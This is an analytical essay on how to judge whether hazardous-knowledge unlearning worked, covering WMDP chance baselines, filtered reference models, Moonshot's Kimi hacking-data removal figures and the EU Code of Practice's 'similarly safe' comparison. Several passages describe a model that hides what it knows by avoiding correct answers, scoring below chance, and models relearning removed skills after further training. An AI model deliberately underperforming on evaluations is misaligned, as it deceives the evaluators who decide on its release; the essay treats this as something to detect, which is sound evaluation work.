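A developer who wants to remove a dangerous capability usually has a subject in mind, not a list of training documents to delete. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must not help with bomb-making should lose only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry. Somebody has to decide this before training a reference model. Retaining too much dangerous knowledge is also far worse than retaining too little, so the two ends of the equivalence margin shouldn't count equally.

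### Is guessing the right target?

Researchers mostly measure removal with WMDP, the 2024 test of hazardous knowledge. Its questions have four options, so random guessing gives about 25% accuracy, and many researchers treat that score as the goal. Ju and colleagues, for example, count accuracy near random choice as success, and the formula by Atil and colleagues gives the maximum score for forgetting at 25% accuracy.

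A model that has never seen a hazardous text may still do better than that. Some WMDP questions ask for the result of a particular experiment, which a model could hardly know without having read about it. Others ask for the most likely explanation of an outcome, and a model that knows ordinary biology can rule out some of the options. If it can rule out two wrong options on half of the questions and none on the rest, it will score 37.5% on average by guessing among the options that remain. The wording of the options can also reveal the answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces two stricter versions of WMDP's biology section: a subset chosen to prevent such shortcuts and a fill-in-the-blank version.

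A score far below 25% is also suspicious, because a model that knew nothing would almost never score so low. On 1,000 questions, the standard error of a guesser's score is √(0.25 × 0.75/1000), or 1.37 points, so a score of 10% is about 11 standard errors below chance. But a model that recognised the right answer to 60% of the questions, avoided it every time and guessed on the rest would score 0.4 × 25% = 10%. Psychologists use the same reasoning to catch people who fake memory loss.

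This only works if the evaluator forces the model to pick one of the four letters. A model that writes its own answers could also score 10% by refusing 60% of the questions and guessing on the rest. A model that hid its knowledge more carefully could pick letters at random and score about 25%, the same as a model that was ignorant or broken.

### Models that never saw the data

For some subjects, researchers have trained a real reference model. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on ordinary data until it scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, and the others on data without most of the text on dangerous biology.

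The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list that another model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. In the second, a small classifier selected which flagged documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, so retraining accounts for almost all of the computation needed to produce such a reference. The models trained on the filtered data had little of the targeted knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

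All the models have the same design and were trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), although the filtered models' training data included some documents twice to reach that number. O'Brien and colleagues published the models, partly as a test-bed for unlearning. Other researchers can therefore take the unfiltered model as the original, apply their own treatment to it, and use a filtered model as the reference.

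O'Brien and colleagues made a similar comparison with circuit breaking, a treatment that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Filtering and circuit breaking were about equally effective on tests of dangerous knowledge, but they differed greatly once the team trained the models further on text about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by treatments applied after training.

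Two models can therefore have matching WMDP scores and still pose very different risks if anyone can download and retrain them. An evaluator can check for this by giving the treated model and the reference the same further training and testing both again. Suppose both score 30% at first, and after the further training the treated model scores 46% and the reference 32%. With 1,000 questions, the 90% interval for the gap runs from 10 to 18 points. The treated model clearly fails, although the first comparison showed no difference.

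The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was supplied with the question, for example by a search tool. Circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood further training combined with supplied documents. An evaluator should therefore test both models with the tools real users would have.

The quality of a filtered reference model depends on its filter. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much, so their strong filter used only the list of terms, which cut 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. In the final stage, the list flagged 9.4% of documents, and the classifier would have kept nearly half of those. A model trained with the strong filter has probably missed much harmless science. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead, because unwanted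 passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. It also cites work in which a new model, trained to imitate an unlearned one, matched a model trained only on harmless data. An equivalence test could check such a claim directly.

Not every dangerous capability can have a retrained reference model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

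### What the Kimi figures can support

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a much larger example. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot found that the model's hacking ability rose steadily with further training, although nobody had set out to teach it to attack systems. The company traced this to security material in the general data used midway through training and in the tasks used for reinforcement learning, where a model practises and earns rewards. It removed the material from both.

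Moonshot then gave its models recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model had three attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives four results, shown here with the number of tasks each would represent if the test had 21.

| Model | Tasks solved | Out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
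| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 7 |

All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the test very likely had 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it had 21, removing the data made a difference of two tasks, and the 95% interval for the effect would run from roughly −11 to 30 percentage points. Comparing the models task by task would not help much. Even if the released model failed the same two tasks as the other version and only two more, the p-value would be 0.5.

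The removal may well have worked, since Moonshot had good reason to expect an effect, but these figures can't show how well. They also can't provide a margin for an equivalence test, because the interval for the whole effect extends below zero. The improvement over K3 is much clearer, with an interval of about 21 to 74 points.

K3.1 Pro is also only a partial reference. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of K3 with more post-training, so it probably kept whatever K3 learned about hacking from its earliest training data. Even with the security material removed, it solved ten more tasks than K3, probably because of general programming skill, which a developer can't filter out of a coding model.

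### Does it matter if a model knows too little?

The best argument for a one-sided threshold is that nobody is harmed if a model has less knowledge of weapons than the reference. Removing a medical record from a model too thoroughly can reveal that somebody's data were deleted, but dangerous knowledge has no owner whose privacy needs protecting. If a treated model scores 42% on dangerous chemistry and the reference scores 52%, and the two are otherwise equally capable, it would be unreasonable to reject the treated model for its lower score.

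I find this argument convincing as far as it goes.

This argument justifies dropping the lower limit on dangerous knowledge as a condition for release, but evaluators still need the reference to show how much a model can work out without training on the hazardous texts. The argument also assumes that a low score means the model knows less and that the treatment damaged nothing else, and an evaluator has to check both.

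The first condition for release should be an upper bound on the hazard, requiring that the treated model not outscore the reference by the margin or more. In the chemistry example, where the margin was 1.8 points, a treated model that exactly matched the reference would need about 9,500 questions for an 80% chance of passing, compared with 13,200 under a two-sided test. A model with a true score of 42% would need only about 220. Developers can therefore pass with far fewer questions if their treatment pushes the score well below the reference, but such a treatment can easily damage performance in nearby subjects.

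The second condition should therefore be a lower bound on the model's knowledge of neighbouring legitimate subjects, such as medicine, toxicology or defensive security. Common utility checks are too broad for this. If virology makes up 1% of a general exam and a treatment lowers the model's virology score from 70% to chance, the overall score falls by less than half a percentage point. Ju and colleagues do much better by separately reporting scores on the MMLU subjects closest to the hazardous ones.

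For these neighbouring questions, the original model is usually a better reference than the filtered one. Suppose the original scores 68% on virology, a filtered model scores 60% because its filter removed harmless papers, and the treated model scores 61%. The treated model scores one point above the filtered model, but users have lost seven points of legitimate knowledge compared with the original. The filtered model's score is still worth reporting because some of that loss may be unavoidable when dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap.

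The two-sided comparison with the reference can then serve as a diagnostic. If the treated model's hazard score is clearly too low, the evaluator must find out why before relying on it. The table illustrates this with invented figures for 1,000 hazardous questions and 5,000 neighbouring ones, where the evaluator requires the model to pick a letter. The hazard column compares each model with the filtered reference, and the neighbouring column compares it with the original. Both columns give 90% intervals in percentage points.

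| Treated model | Hazard score | Hazard difference | Neighbouring difference | What the evaluator finds next | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Required* | | *Below 1.8* | *Above −3* | | |
| Precise removal | 45% | −10.7 to −3.3 | −2.5 to 0.5 | Sensible wrong answers, slow relearning | Pass |
| Blunt removal | 30% | −25.5 to −18.5 | −11.6 to −8.4 | | Fail |
| Babbles on the topic | 25% | −30.4 to −23.6 | −2.5 to 0.5 | Gibberish, fast relearning | Depends on the release |
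| Hides what it knows | 10% | −45.0 to −39.0 | −1.5 to 1.5 | Score below chance | Fail |

Three of the four meet both conditions, and only the follow-up distinguishes them. The babbling model may be acceptable if the company keeps the weights private and can stop users from training it further. If the company publishes the weights, the treatment offers little protection because the model can relearn quickly. The model that hides its knowledge should fail in either case, because nobody knows what would cause that knowledge to reappear in its outputs.

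### When the reference is too dangerous

A treated model could match its reference perfectly and still be unsafe to release. If K3.1 Pro were the reference, a matching model would solve about four fifths of Moonshot's hacking tasks. An equivalence test would show that the treatment worked as well as leaving the data out of training, which may not be enough to make the model safe.

The evaluator therefore also needs a fixed ceiling, based on what a person could do with the model's help. The upper end of the treated model's interval must be below both this ceiling and the limit set by the reference. Suppose the ceiling is 60% and the reference scores 81%. Removing the data only brings the score down to 81%, so other measures, such as refusals or scrambled internal activity, must lower it by at least another 21 points. The developer can use the reference to see how much of the protection depends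 on such measures, which further training may undo more easily than data removal. If the developer plans to publish the weights and has no measure that survives retraining, it shouldn't publish them.

Moonshot used a relative ceiling instead. According to Maier, the company did not want an open model to extend what attackers can do, and it said K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders. This is a reasonable way to assess the extra risk from one release, but a ceiling that follows other companies' models rises whenever they improve. Closed and open models also carry different risks at the same score. A company can monitor or withdraw a closed model, but Constantin points out that nobody can recall an open one once people have downloaded it.

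### Europe's rule for similarly safe models

European policy already contains a comparison of this kind. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Under that chapter, a developer whose model is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model* can skip some of the work, such as bringing in independent evaluators or publishing a summary of its safety report on the model.

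*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that releases three sizes of a model together. If the company shows that the largest is safe and gives the smaller ones similar protections, the smaller ones may qualify by comparison with it. The reference here is an approved model, even if its training included dangerous data.

The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. It must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. The new model's scores on all relevant benchmarks must also be "lower than or equal to" the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The web edition in *AI Act Documents* adds that the benchmarks must cover both general abilities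 and those specific to the risk.

The Code gives no figure for this margin and names no statistical test. It allows small increases that don't materially raise the risk, and it requires the developer to add a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty but doesn't specify how wide. The glossary mentions sample size, statistical significance and power, but only as examples of how a developer might show that an evaluation is sound.

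Suppose the reference model scores 60% on 1,000 questions and the new model scores 61%. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to 4.6 points. A developer could call the gap negligible because it isn't statistically significant, while a regulator who wanted proof that the increase was below 2 points would call the same result inconclusive. Allowing no margin at all would be too strict, because a new model exactly as capable as the reference would have only about one chance in a thousand of scoring no higher on all of ten independent benchmarks.

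A non-inferiority test, with a margin set in advance for each benchmark, would suit the rule well. The width of the confidence interval would then be the "safety margin".

The benchmark condition has no lower limit, so a broken model would satisfy it. That is defensible for a rule about danger, provided the low scores reflect a real lack of capability. Elsewhere, the Code requires evaluators to guard against models that underperform on purpose and to have the resources to find bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

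The Code handles gradual drift, or bio-creep, better than margins. A safe reference model must have either gone through the full risk assessment or been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. So a model that skipped part of the assessment because it resembled an earlier model can't become the reference for the next one. If a reference loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.
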